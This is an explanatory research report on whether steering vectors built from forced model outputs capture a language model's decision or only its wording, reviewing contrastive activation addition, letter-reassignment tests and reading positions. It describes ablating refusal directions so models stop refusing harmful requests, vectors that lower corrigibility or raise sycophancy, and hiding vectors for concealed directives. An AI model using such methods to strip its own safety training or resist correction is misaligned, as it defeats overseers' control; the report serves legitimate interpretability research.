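# Whether Steering Vectors Built from Forced Outputs Capture a Model's Decision or Only Its Wording

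## What steering vectors are and what forcing an output changes

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers add the vector to the activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. This does not alter the weights, the numbers fixed by training, so leaving the vector out restores the original model. Turner and colleagues described the additive form of the method in 2023. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses in controlling personas, following instructions, reducing hallucination and altering a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety training.

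Computing a steering vector requires examples of a behaviour and of its opposite. Experimenters can conveniently get both by writing the model's replies themselves. In ordinary use, whatever settles the model's choice comes before the words that express it. If an experimenter supplies the words, the model may never have made the choice, and the vector may capture only the wording.

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) give a model an instruction, such as "Explain dark matter", with the reply already begun. The reply opens with "Sorry I can't" in one version and "Sure! Let me" in the other, and they record the activations at those added words. They combine 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, with 100 typical openings to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then extract a refusal vector by principal component analysis,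 which finds the direction along which the recorded activations vary most. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on selective refusal, builds a comparison vector from the same kind of material by subtracting the average activation over the forced acceptances from the average over the forced refusals.

Adding the vector can make a model refuse a harmless request. When Lee and colleagues added theirs to a small Qwen chat model and asked for two countries that use the euro, the model replied that it was not able to provide the information. But a chat model would almost certainly explain dark matter without intervention, so the experimenters, not the model, chose the refusals used to build the vector.

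A forced output is text that the experimenter supplies rather than text the model samples. Prefilling means fixing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue. Teacher forcing means running the model over a complete reply and reading its activations along the way. The supplied text can come from the model itself. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, describes teacher forcing MiniMax-M2.5 on replies that the model had generated earlier.

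### Activations and how to change them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in their survey of the field:

new x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately. The running total x is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, or hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the final token to compute a probability for each possible next token.

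The commonest way to compute a steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (average activation on one class of examples) − (average activation on the other)

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the averaging cancels out features unrelated to the behaviour, provided that they have the same distribution in both classes, and leaves the direction that separates the classes. If one class also has longer prompts or different topics, that difference stays in the vector.

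To steer a model, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Too large an α makes the text incoherent. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. If u is v scaled to length one, the new activation is h − (h·u)u. Wang and colleagues treat the two operations as complementary: adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it gives evidence on whether the behaviour depends on it.

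A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from an activation. If it succeeds, the activation contains information about that property, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may not use it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see what they cause. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If overwriting one activation moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so it misses parts of the model that handle the language or the type of fact. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of copying. Restoring a behaviour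 in a run that lacked it shows that an activation is sufficient, while breaking the behaviour in a run that had it shows that the activation is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

### Why a forced word cannot reach backwards

In these models, a later token does not affect the activations of an earlier one. For each token, the attention block scores the tokens in the text, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens hold. Before the conversion, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. The mask dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer architecture. Because the mask is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a structural constraint and not a learned preference, a model cannot learn to bypass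 it.

In the first layer, the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. The second layer combines first-layer activations at positions 1 to t, so its activation at position t also depends only on those tokens. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Software that runs language models relies on this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the stored attention data for past tokens never change, so a program can keep them instead of recomputing them for each new token.

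The two dark matter runs contain the same tokens up to the end of the prompt, so their activations up to that point are identical at every layer, and subtracting one run from the other gives zero. The first difference appears at the first forced word that differs. If the model had formed an inclination to explain dark matter by the end of the prompt, that inclination is equally strong in both runs, including the one whose reply begins with an apology.

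Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, call this property prefix invariance, meaning that if two inputs agree through position t, their outputs through t also agree. They found an exception in the eight-bit number format MXFP8, where blocks of 32 consecutive tokens share a scale for rounding. A large value at a later token can alter the rounding of an earlier one, even though the later token has zero attention weight. When they changed only later values, earlier outputs changed in a stock eight-bit routine but not in the 16-bit format BF16. Adding text has a smaller effect in any format, because it changes the order in which the hardware sums numbers and can shift the last digits. With Qwen3-4B-Base at 32K tokens, processing the whole text and processing only its beginning gave different most likely next tokens in 0.015% of cases in BF16 and 0.416% in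 the eight-bit routine. In ordinary steering experiments, the two runs match up to the forced word except in the last digits.

### What the subtraction removes

A toy model makes the consequence exact. It is an illustration and measures no real network. Let D stand for the model's own inclination at the end of the prompt, +1 to refuse and −1 to comply. Let T stand for the forced token, +1 for a word of refusal and −1 for a word of acceptance. Suppose that the activation at the forced token is

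h = aD + bT + cDT

where a, b and c are separate directions. The part aD is the inclination that attention carries over from the prompt, and bT is the mark of the word itself. The part cDT records fit: the product DT is +1 when the forced word agrees with the inclination and −1 when it goes against it. Anything else in the prompt contributes equally to both runs and can be left out. The two runs on one prompt then give

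forced refusal: aD + b + cD

forced acceptance: aD − b − cD

difference: 2b + 2cD

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) pair examples that differ only in the answer letter after a question. They say they pair examples this closely so that confounding variables cancel. In the toy model, this also cancels the inherited decision, aD, which the model had made before the letter.

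Averaging over many prompts gives 2b + 2c × (mean of D), which does not contain a. Suppose the model is inclined to refuse eight prompts out of ten. Eight differences equal 2b + 2c and two equal 2b − 2c, so the mean of D is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the vector is 2b + 1.2c. If the model were inclined to refuse exactly half the prompts, the vector would be 2b, which reflects only the word. With instructions as harmless as the one about dark matter, D is −1 for almost every prompt, so the vector is close to 2b − 2c, which mixes the effect of having uttered a refusal with the effect of having uttered something against the model's inclination.

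A steering vector can also be built without forced text. The researcher lets the model answer freely, groups the prompts by what the model did, and reads the activation at the end of each prompt, before the reply begins. Because there is no T yet, the state is aD and the difference between the groups is 2a. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general distinction between a state read immediately before a behaviour, here called the pre-output state, and a state read after the text already shows the behaviour, here called the post-output state. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) includes a pre-output vector, a difference of means taken before the first word of reasoning and meant to capture the model's leaning towards calling a software tool.

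When examples are sorted by the model's free choice, the two groups no longer contain the same prompts. A model refuses some requests because of their subject matter, which then enters the vector along with *a*. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by drawing its examples from one source, 2,500 items of the BeaverTails safety dataset, and dividing the harmful prompts by whether the unsteered model refused or complied.

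A researcher can also let the model answer freely and read the activation at the word it produced. Then T equals D, the state is (a + b)D + c, and the subtraction gives 2a + 2b. This vector contains the decision and the wording in equal measure.

There is independent reason to expect the fit term, DT, even though a model that only added D and T would not contain it. The essay *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points to a method for finding "truth" inside models that appends opposite answers to the same question. Whether the completed text is true depends on whether the appended answer matches the correct one, so it has the same structure as DT. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report and presents evidence that contrasts between appended answers follow the model's own answer probabilities.

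Fit can also mislead a probe. If a researcher trains a probe for D only on runs with forced refusals, T is always +1, the signal is (a + c)D, and the probe cannot separate a from c. On forced acceptances the signal becomes (a − c)D, and if a and c are equally strong and at right angles, the probe's accuracy falls to chance. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses this failure and gives a partial reason why it need not be total. In the paper's small artificial network, reading out the combined feature took much larger weights than reading out the plain one, so standard training methods, which penalise large weights, would tend to favour the plain one.

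Wang and colleagues compared two sets of directions in real models. They built one from the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, and the other from refusing and affirming replies to the same harmless question. They instructed the model to write these replies but removed the instruction before reading the activations, so the pairs match the forced case above. In both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a single prompt-based direction could produce refusals of harmless questions, and ablating it could suppress refusals of harmful ones. Even five reply-based directions together gave no reliable control. Llama still refused in all four test settings after they were ablated. In Qwen, ablating them changed refusals but made the text less coherent.

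We would expect this result if the replies had yielded b and the prompts something nearer to a. But the experiment cannot settle this, because it varies more than where the direction is read. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in content as well as in the model's inclination to refuse. The prompt-based direction also did little to stop the model from refusing harmless questions when a system prompt had ordered it to refuse, so the direction does not represent a general decision to refuse either.

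### Where the cancellation argument stops

The derivation covers only what the state at the forced word inherits, not what the model computes once the word is there. In training text, refusal words mostly come from someone who is refusing, and the continuation fits. Predicting what follows "Sorry I can't" may therefore activate the same circuit that the model's own decision to refuse would have activated. In the toy model, b would then overlap with a. For example, if b is the sum of a pure wording direction w and half of a, then 2b equals 2w + a, and the forced vector contains a good deal of the decision direction even though the model's actual inclination on those prompts has dropped out. The extent of the overlap has to be measured, because causal masking does not determine it.

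The cancellation also fails when the two runs differ before the reply begins. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) puts 20 questions to Qwen3.5-9B under five system prompts that call for a behaviour and five that call for its opposite, with five samples of each combination. It averages the activations over the reply tokens alone, but the system prompt can still affect the vector because every reply token can draw on it through attention. If the model obeys its instructions, D changes sign together with T, and the difference is again 2a + 2b, plus whatever trace the instruction itself leaves. The hiding vectors in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* also come from paired system prompts, so teacher forcing does not show that a vector lacks the decision unless one also knows what came before the forced text.

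Real inclinations also vary by degree instead of being plus or minus one, and a network need not keep its terms in separate directions. The toy model shows what a recipe for building vectors cannot capture, but finding out what a given vector contains takes experiments.

### Four tests for a decision

Here, a decision is an internal state that exists before the output, predicts it, and changes it when altered. Verbalization is producing the words that express the choice. Each of the three parts of the definition of a decision can be tested, and a fourth test separates the choice from its usual wording.

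| Test | If the vector carries the decision | If the vector carries only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Presence before the output | Activations at the end of the prompt already vary along it | It becomes active only once the words appear, or as the next word is about to appear |
| Prediction of free choices | Its reading before the reply tells which requests the model will refuse, among requests of similar content | Its reading tells little beyond which words are coming |
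| Change when altered | Adding it produces the choice and ablating it removes the choice | Adding it can bring out the words; after ablation the model makes the same choice in other words |
| New wording | The effect follows the choice when the answer takes another form | The effect fades, or follows the old words even where they now mean the opposite |

Finding a steering vector's direction in the activations before the output begins is weaker evidence than it seems that the vector captures the decision. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt, so that activation may already encode an upcoming "Sorry". A direction that captures only wording could therefore appear there too. Reading the activations several tokens earlier helps distinguish the two, as does using a format in which refusals begin with a different word.

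Testing whether a direction predicts a model's decision to refuse requires prompts with matched content, such as similarly dangerous requests that the model treats differently. Otherwise, a direction that tracked only how dangerous a request sounds would predict most refusals, because models refuse dangerous requests, even though it would not represent the decision itself.

Altering a model's activations tests whether a direction that can be read from them also affects behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a variable can be readable in a model's activations without any causal connection to its choices, and that reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone. Adding a direction is a weaker test than ablating it. Adding b at each new token makes the state resemble one in which the model has just written a refusal, and a model trained to continue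 text coherently will keep refusing. The euro reply could be explained this way. Ablation before the reply begins is harder to explain by wording, provided that the text stays coherent and the model then does what it would have refused to do.

In the last test, the researcher changes how the answer looks but keeps the choice the same, for instance by having the letter B, rather than A, mean "refuse". This should show whether a vector made from forced letters pushes the model towards a letter or towards a choice.

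A forced-output vector may capture the model's decision only in part. If b overlaps a, readings along the vector will vary somewhat at the end of the prompt and predict choices better than chance, and the vector will keep part of its effect under new wording. If c dominates, the readings give no signal before the forced word, and afterward they depend on whether the word matched the model's inclination.

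## Vectors from multiple-choice answers, tested by reassigning the letters

Contrastive activation addition is the standard way to make a steering vector from forced outputs. Panickssery and colleagues start with two-option questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where option A consents and option B declines. The researchers append "(A)" to one copy of each question and "(B)" to another, run the model on both, and record the activation at each letter. The vector is the mean activation at the letters of answers that show the behaviour, minus the mean at the letters of answers that go against it. These means are taken over 290 to 1,000 questions, depending on the behaviour. To steer the model, they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

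They built vectors for seven behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models. The behaviours include refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or change). They tested each vector on 50 new questions in the same format. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

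The model chooses none of the letters in these pairs. Panickssery and colleagues argue that a forced letter still represents the behaviour well, because the model goes on to justify whichever option they appended. After a sycophantic letter, it gives reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Since the rest of a reply usually fits its opening letter, they suggest that the model "decides" at the letter. But a model that defends letters it did not choose would show the same consistency, so the consistency does not show where the choice was made. It does make it more plausible that a forced word's effect on the activations overlaps with the direction of a real decision.

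### What randomising the letters removes

The activation at an appended letter depends partly on which letter it is. When Panickssery and colleagues projected these activations onto two dimensions, they could always separate the As from the Bs. The activations began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. If option A always showed the behaviour, the average difference would combine the difference in behaviour with the difference between the letters. Tan and colleagues randomise which letter stands for the behaviour so that they do not simply extract a vector for "A" against "B".

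The toy model from the previous section shows what this achieves. Let D again be the model's own inclination. Let L be +1 for the letter A and −1 for B, and let M be +1 if the option behind the forced letter shows the behaviour and −1 if it does not. The mark of the forced word now has two parts, k for the letter and m for its meaning in that question:

h = aD + kL + mM + cDM

If A shows the behaviour, the difference within the pair is 2k + 2m + 2cD. If B shows it, the difference is −2k + 2m + 2cD. Over a balanced set, the letter terms cancel and the vector is 2m + 2c × (mean of D). If A showed the behaviour in 60% of questions, 0.4k would remain. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* averages over both option orders, which has a similar effect to balancing. The vector still contains m, the trace of having given an answer with a certain meaning, while the inherited decision, aD, still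 cancels.

Even with balanced data, the letters can influence how well a vector works. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two letters' scores changed as they raised the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the gap moved the wrong way for almost half of the questions. The vector for one corrigibility dataset worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while one for a self-awareness dataset worked better when the target answer was A. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", vectors tended to work better towards "Yes". These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little of it in others. Datasets that steered well in one model also tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so much of the unreliability seems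 to come from the questions.

Researchers still use the method in much the same form. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it to the same seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, appending complete answers and reading the activation at the answer. Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer, then chose the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. The chosen settings shifted the probability of the behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. When Raj randomly chose whether to reverse each pair before averaging, the average effect was 0.001. The effect therefore depends on which answer in each pair shows the behaviour, and an arbitrary vector of the same size does not produce it. But this control keeps the multiple-choice format,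 so it cannot separate a choice from the usual way of expressing it.

### One vector under six answer keys

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep a steering vector fixed and change which label each answer letter stands for. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. Each prompt describes a scenario, lists "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:". The researchers build the vector by reading the activation at the end of each prompt and averaging the differences between scenarios with the same setting and behaviour but different labels.

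They call this contrastive activation addition, but unlike Panickssery and colleagues, they don't append an answer letter, so their vectors come from the model's states before it produces output. They also assign the letters the same way throughout the construction, so C always means "expected". This completely confounds letter and meaning in the vector, and only reassigning the letters can separate them.

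Under the original key, A means taboo and C means expected, so adding the taboo-to-expected vector should raise C relative to A whether the vector encodes the judgement or the letters. Reassigning the letters so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal separates these explanations. Adding the same vector should then raise A relative to B if it encodes the judgement, but C relative to A if it encodes the letters.

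For every key, Gao and colleagues compute a letter effect and a meaning effect, both changes in log-likelihood, and subtract the effect of random vectors of the same length. The letter effect compares the two letters that stood for the target and starting labels when the vector was built, and the meaning effect compares the letters that stand for them under the current key. The averages below cover four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected.

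| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 on this scale multiplies the odds of one letter over the other by about 100, so the vector looks very effective under the original key. Under the five new keys, the letter effect stays between 3.00 and 4.13, but the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18. Under two of these keys, adding a vector meant to favour a label makes that label less likely relative to its alternative.

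Some arithmetic on the table gives a rough idea of the mixture. Suppose the vector raises the target's old letter by p and lowers the starting label's old letter by p, whatever those letters now mean. Suppose it also raises the letter that now has the target meaning by q and lowers the letter that now has the starting meaning by q. Under the original key, the letter effect and the meaning effect are both 2p + 2q. Averaged over the three contrasts, a key that swaps two labels gives a letter effect of 2p and a meaning effect of 2q. A key that moves all three labels gives a letter effect of 2p − q and a meaning effect of 2q − p.

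The three swaps in the table average 3.63 and 0.92, so p is about 1.81 and q about 0.46. With these values, the predicted effect under the original key is 4.55, close to the measured 4.63. For the keys that move all three labels, the predicted effects are 3.17 and −0.89, and the measured averages are 3.04 and −0.65. By this estimate, about four fifths of the original effect came from the letters and one fifth from the meaning.

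In these tests, A was always in the top row, so an apparent effect of the letter could have come from the row. Gao and colleagues therefore tested every combination of the six keys, all six row orders and three sets of symbols: A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3. The effect followed the symbol more than the row in every model, but it was much stronger with the original letters. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, where Z and 3 replaced C. Much of the vector's effect therefore depends on the particular letters used to build it, and a smaller part extends to symbols in the same position in other sets.

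The models might also have misunderstood the new keys. Without steering, they classified only about half of the scenarios correctly, when guessing would get one third right. But the letter effect still exceeded the meaning effect in the 309 test pairs that a model classified correctly under all six keys.

### Where the letters enter

Gao and colleagues took these measurements about three quarters of the way through each model. They repeated the test at four depths, with vectors rescaled to the same length, and scored it by changes in the options' probabilities. The letter effect was 0.065 at 50% depth, 0.130 at 62.5%, 0.215 at 75% and 0.160 at 87.5%. At 50% depth, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.061. From 62.5% onwards, the letter effect was larger on average, although it overtook the meaning effect later in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama and Mistral.

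The large letter effects in the table come from a deeper layer than researchers usually choose, so they may not fully apply to ordinary steering. Panickssery and colleagues found their strongest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model. Raj selected layers between 35% and 52% of the way through three of the four models, and later layers in the fourth, Qwen.

To find the part of the vector responsible, Gao and colleagues computed a gradient for each of many prompts: the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the score of one letter over another. They kept the 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, that captured more than 90% of these gradients. They then split the steering vector into a part inside these dimensions and a part perpendicular to them, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to that of the whole vector.

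The part inside held 15.4% of the squared length, or about 39% of the length, and kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The remaining part held 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0% of the letter effect. Its meaning effect was only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector, so there is little sign that it contained the judgement with the letters removed. A vector built directly from the average letter gradient, without a contrast between scenarios, produced almost twice the letter effect of the original. The model's sensitivity to letters is therefore enough to reproduce the result.

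These vectors show that reading an activation before the answer is not enough to get a decision vector. By the later layers at "Answer:", the model may already have translated its judgement into a letter, much as the end of a prompt may already encode an upcoming "Sorry". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives a more direct example, in which the full activation from a question with lettered options was copied into one with options numbered 1 to 4. In 44.0% of 150 pairs, the model then answered with the first question's letter, which was not among the second question's options. It gave the number corresponding to the first question's choice in only 7.3% of pairs, although the same copying transferred the choice in 75.3% when both questions used letters.

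Reading the vector earlier avoids the letters, but the resulting vector has little effect on the answer. When Gao and colleagues read it at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004, and the meaning effect was only 0.007. Rescaling the earlier vector to the length of the later one did not restore the meaning effect. Adding the earlier vector at the position where they had read it also left the letter effect near zero. The question has not yet appeared at that position, so there may be no decision to extract. The scenario's activations may still contain information about social norms that adding a vector does not bring into the answer. Ye and colleagues examine where to read a vector more generally.

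Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a link between steering and output tokens in simpler tasks. Billa used prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and took the vectors from activations grouped by the correct next word, again without forcing an answer. A model converts its last activation into token scores with a fixed matrix, after a normalising step. Billa applied the same conversion to each steering vector to see which tokens it favoured. If C is the conversion, h the activation and d the vector, then approximately

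C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so a vector that gives a high score to the target word should make that word more likely. Across three models, the target word's score correlated with the increase in its probability at 0.73 to 0.84.

Adding vectors in the early layers had no effect, even though a trained probe classified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy from the first layer on. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to replace London with Paris did nothing at the middle layer, but at layer 22 of 26 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The correlation is partly a result of the test, since Billa measured success by the probability of a single word. A vector can pass this kind of test just by promoting the right word, so success is weak evidence that it captures a decision.

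### Where the effect follows the meaning

Gao and colleagues got a different result when they ran the same test on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset in which the model judges an action as bad, ok or good. Under all five new keys, the average meaning effect was positive, from 0.067 to 0.196, and larger than the letter effect. Depth may explain the difference, because they took the Llama and Mistral vectors from layer 16 of 32, where letters had mattered less on NormBank. But the task, the steering strength and the pairs also differed. Good and bad actions in Social Chemistry 101 differ in subject matter, whereas the NormBank pairs keep the setting and behaviour the same.

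On MNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the letter effect was larger on average than the meaning effect under every new key. Qwen was the exception, with a larger meaning effect under all five. Its meaning effect had also been larger on NormBank when the researchers varied the rows and symbols. Qwen's accuracy does not fully explain this, because Gemma showed the largest letter advantage of the four models despite classifying 64% to 67% of the MNLI items correctly without steering, well above chance.

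Gao and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they built a new NormBank vector by averaging the directions from all six keys, the three-letter version of randomising A and B. In the test with varied rows and symbols, the letter advantage shrank in all four models. It reversed in Llama and Gemma, where the vector now shifted answers more by meaning than by letter, but a small letter advantage remained in Mistral. The apparent success under the original key fell from 4.62 to 1.26, even though the new vector had the same length. Most of the original gain had therefore depended on building and testing the vector with the same key.

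When the model had to answer with the label itself, such as "expected", the balanced vector produced a larger gain than the original (3.91 against 2.85). The vector could work for words as well as letters because it encodes the label word rather than a judgement about the scenario. As a control, Gao and colleagues built a vector from prompts that contained only the label words, and it raised the score of the corresponding word by 2.62.

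They also tested the vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, which do come from forced letters. For refusal and hallucination, swapping A and B left 94% to 110% of the original effect. If a vector had pushed towards a fixed letter, the swap would have reversed its effect on every question. These forced-output vectors pass the test that the NormBank vectors failed, and they carry something closer to m, the meaning of the chosen option, than to k, the letter. A test with a list of options cannot show whether m includes the decision to behave that way.

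### From options to free text

Free text offers no option to select, so the model has to show the behaviour itself. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate such replies and reported that their vectors moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction, though by very different amounts. At a strength of one in the smaller Llama 2 model, the refusal vector left the average refusal score at 4.62, while the corrigibility vector raised the corrigibility score from 2.82 to 4.70.

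Later tests also found little increase in refusal in free text. Gao and colleagues applied the published refusal vector to both Llama 2 models. In the multiple-choice test, it raised the refusing option's score relative to the other option's by 3.76 in the larger model and 2.80 in the smaller one. In free text, at twice the strength, refusal changed by −0.13 on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). Three language models rated these replies, and their combined scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample.

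Across four models, Raj found that subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average free-text score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, but adding it did not raise the score, which fell slightly to 2.51. The scale left room for an increase, so a ceiling on the average score does not explain why adding the vector failed to raise it. In these experiments, making a model favour an option worded "I refuse" did not make it refuse more often when it wrote its own reply.

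Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern. In the tests of Gao and colleagues, the published vector did not make the models choose sycophantic options more often, but it raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points out of ten, mostly in the smaller model. In Raj's experiments, the free-text score also rose, from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. Results for hallucination were less consistent. The score rose by 1.60 points in the Llama 2 tests, mostly in the larger model, but in Raj's experiments it rose by about the same amount with the vector added as with it subtracted.

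The sycophancy result is hard to explain if vectors from forced letters contain only a preference for letters or listed options, because the vector affects replies that contain neither. But the experimenters add the vector at every token of the reply, so it could make each sentence more agreeable without changing a choice the model had made before it began to write.

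## States read before a behaviour appears compared with states read after it

Panickssery and colleagues read their vectors at an answer letter that already showed the behaviour, while Gao and colleagues read theirs just before the letter. The two groups also used different models, tasks and steering strengths, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the reading position. Ye and colleagues kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the text and tokens from which they computed the vector, a choice they call activation source selection.

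The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 20 targets. Eleven targets were everyday things for the model to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were moods and styles, such as anger or heavy use of emoji. The other two were refusing every question and giving nonsensical answers. For each target, the researchers built a vector from 16 texts and added it while the model answered generic questions, such as "What supports creativity?". A separate language model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable, so an answer like "cat cat cat" failed. Its ratings matched independent labels on 87% of 400 sampled answers.

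The prompt-only texts contained an instruction, such as to answer every question with many emojis, followed by a question. The prompt-plus-answer texts added a forced output, a reply that obeyed the instruction. The answer-only texts contained just the reply. From each text, the researchers took either the activation at the last token or the average activation over all tokens.

They then turned the activations into vectors in five ways. The first two were a plain average and a difference of means. The next two applied principal component analysis, one to the activations and the other to the differences between paired examples. The fifth used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They found no suitable autoencoder for Qwen, so the Qwen figures cover four methods. The table gives success rates averaged over the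 methods and the four families of targets, using the best layers and strength for each vector.

| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | all, averaged | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt plus answer | last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt plus answer | all, averaged | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
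| Answer only | last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | all, averaged | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Vectors read at the end of the prompt, before any reply, did best on average. Vectors averaged over the answer succeeded less than half as often, although the answer displayed the behaviour openly. Picking the best settings on the test questions could have exaggerated the difference, so Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with settings chosen on other questions. The end-of-prompt vectors still led by 0.198 in Llama, 0.287 in Qwen and 0.281 in Gemma.

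### Sentences cut off before the target

At the end of a prompt, the model may still be several words away from the behaviour. To read the model's state closer to the behaviour, Ye and colleagues wrote replies that stop just before the target. One text for the target "dog" ends with "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". They put an instruction, three complete example replies that mention dogs, or both before the unfinished reply, and read the state at the last token. A refusal begins with the first word of the reply, so for that target they left the reply empty.

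Averaged over the three models, vectors from texts with both an instruction and examples succeeded 55.1% of the time, the highest rate of any source in the table. Vectors from texts with only the instruction succeeded 48.3% of the time, and those from texts with only the examples 21.4%.

States read before and after a behaviour appears are harder to compare when the behaviour is a mood or style. Once a cheerful reply has begun, the model has to keep it cheerful, so an activation in the middle of the reply reflects both the words already written and those still to come. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country, where the model has nothing left to do once it has answered. In all three models, vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over a question and its answer, though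 the averaged vectors still had some effect.

But this comparison changes the context as well as the timing. The texts that stop before the answer include an instruction, examples or both, while the text with the answer is a single pair of words. A stricter test would add the answer to the same context and read the activation there.

The main experiment comes close to that test. Its prompt-only and prompt-plus-answer texts contain the same instruction, and both can be read at the last token. The average falls from 0.476 to 0.248 when the answer is present. In the detailed results for Gemma, averaged here over the five methods, the fall does not occur for every target.

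| Target (Gemma) | End of prompt | End of answer, after the prompt | End of answer, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods and styles | 0.763 | 0.463 | 0.455 |
| Everyday things | 0.522 | 0.687 | 0.139 |
| Nonsense | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.257 |
| Refusal | 0.477 | 0.042 | 0.467 |

The vectors for everyday things and nonsense worked better when read after the answer. For refusal, a vector read at the end of a refusal that followed an instruction had almost no effect, while one read from refusal text alone worked about as well as one read at the end of the prompt. Timing cannot explain the difference between the first two, because both were read at the end of a finished refusal. The refusal results come from one target and 80 questions, so small differences between them mean little. Still, these results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that directions from written replies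 did not reliably control refusal in Qwen and Llama.

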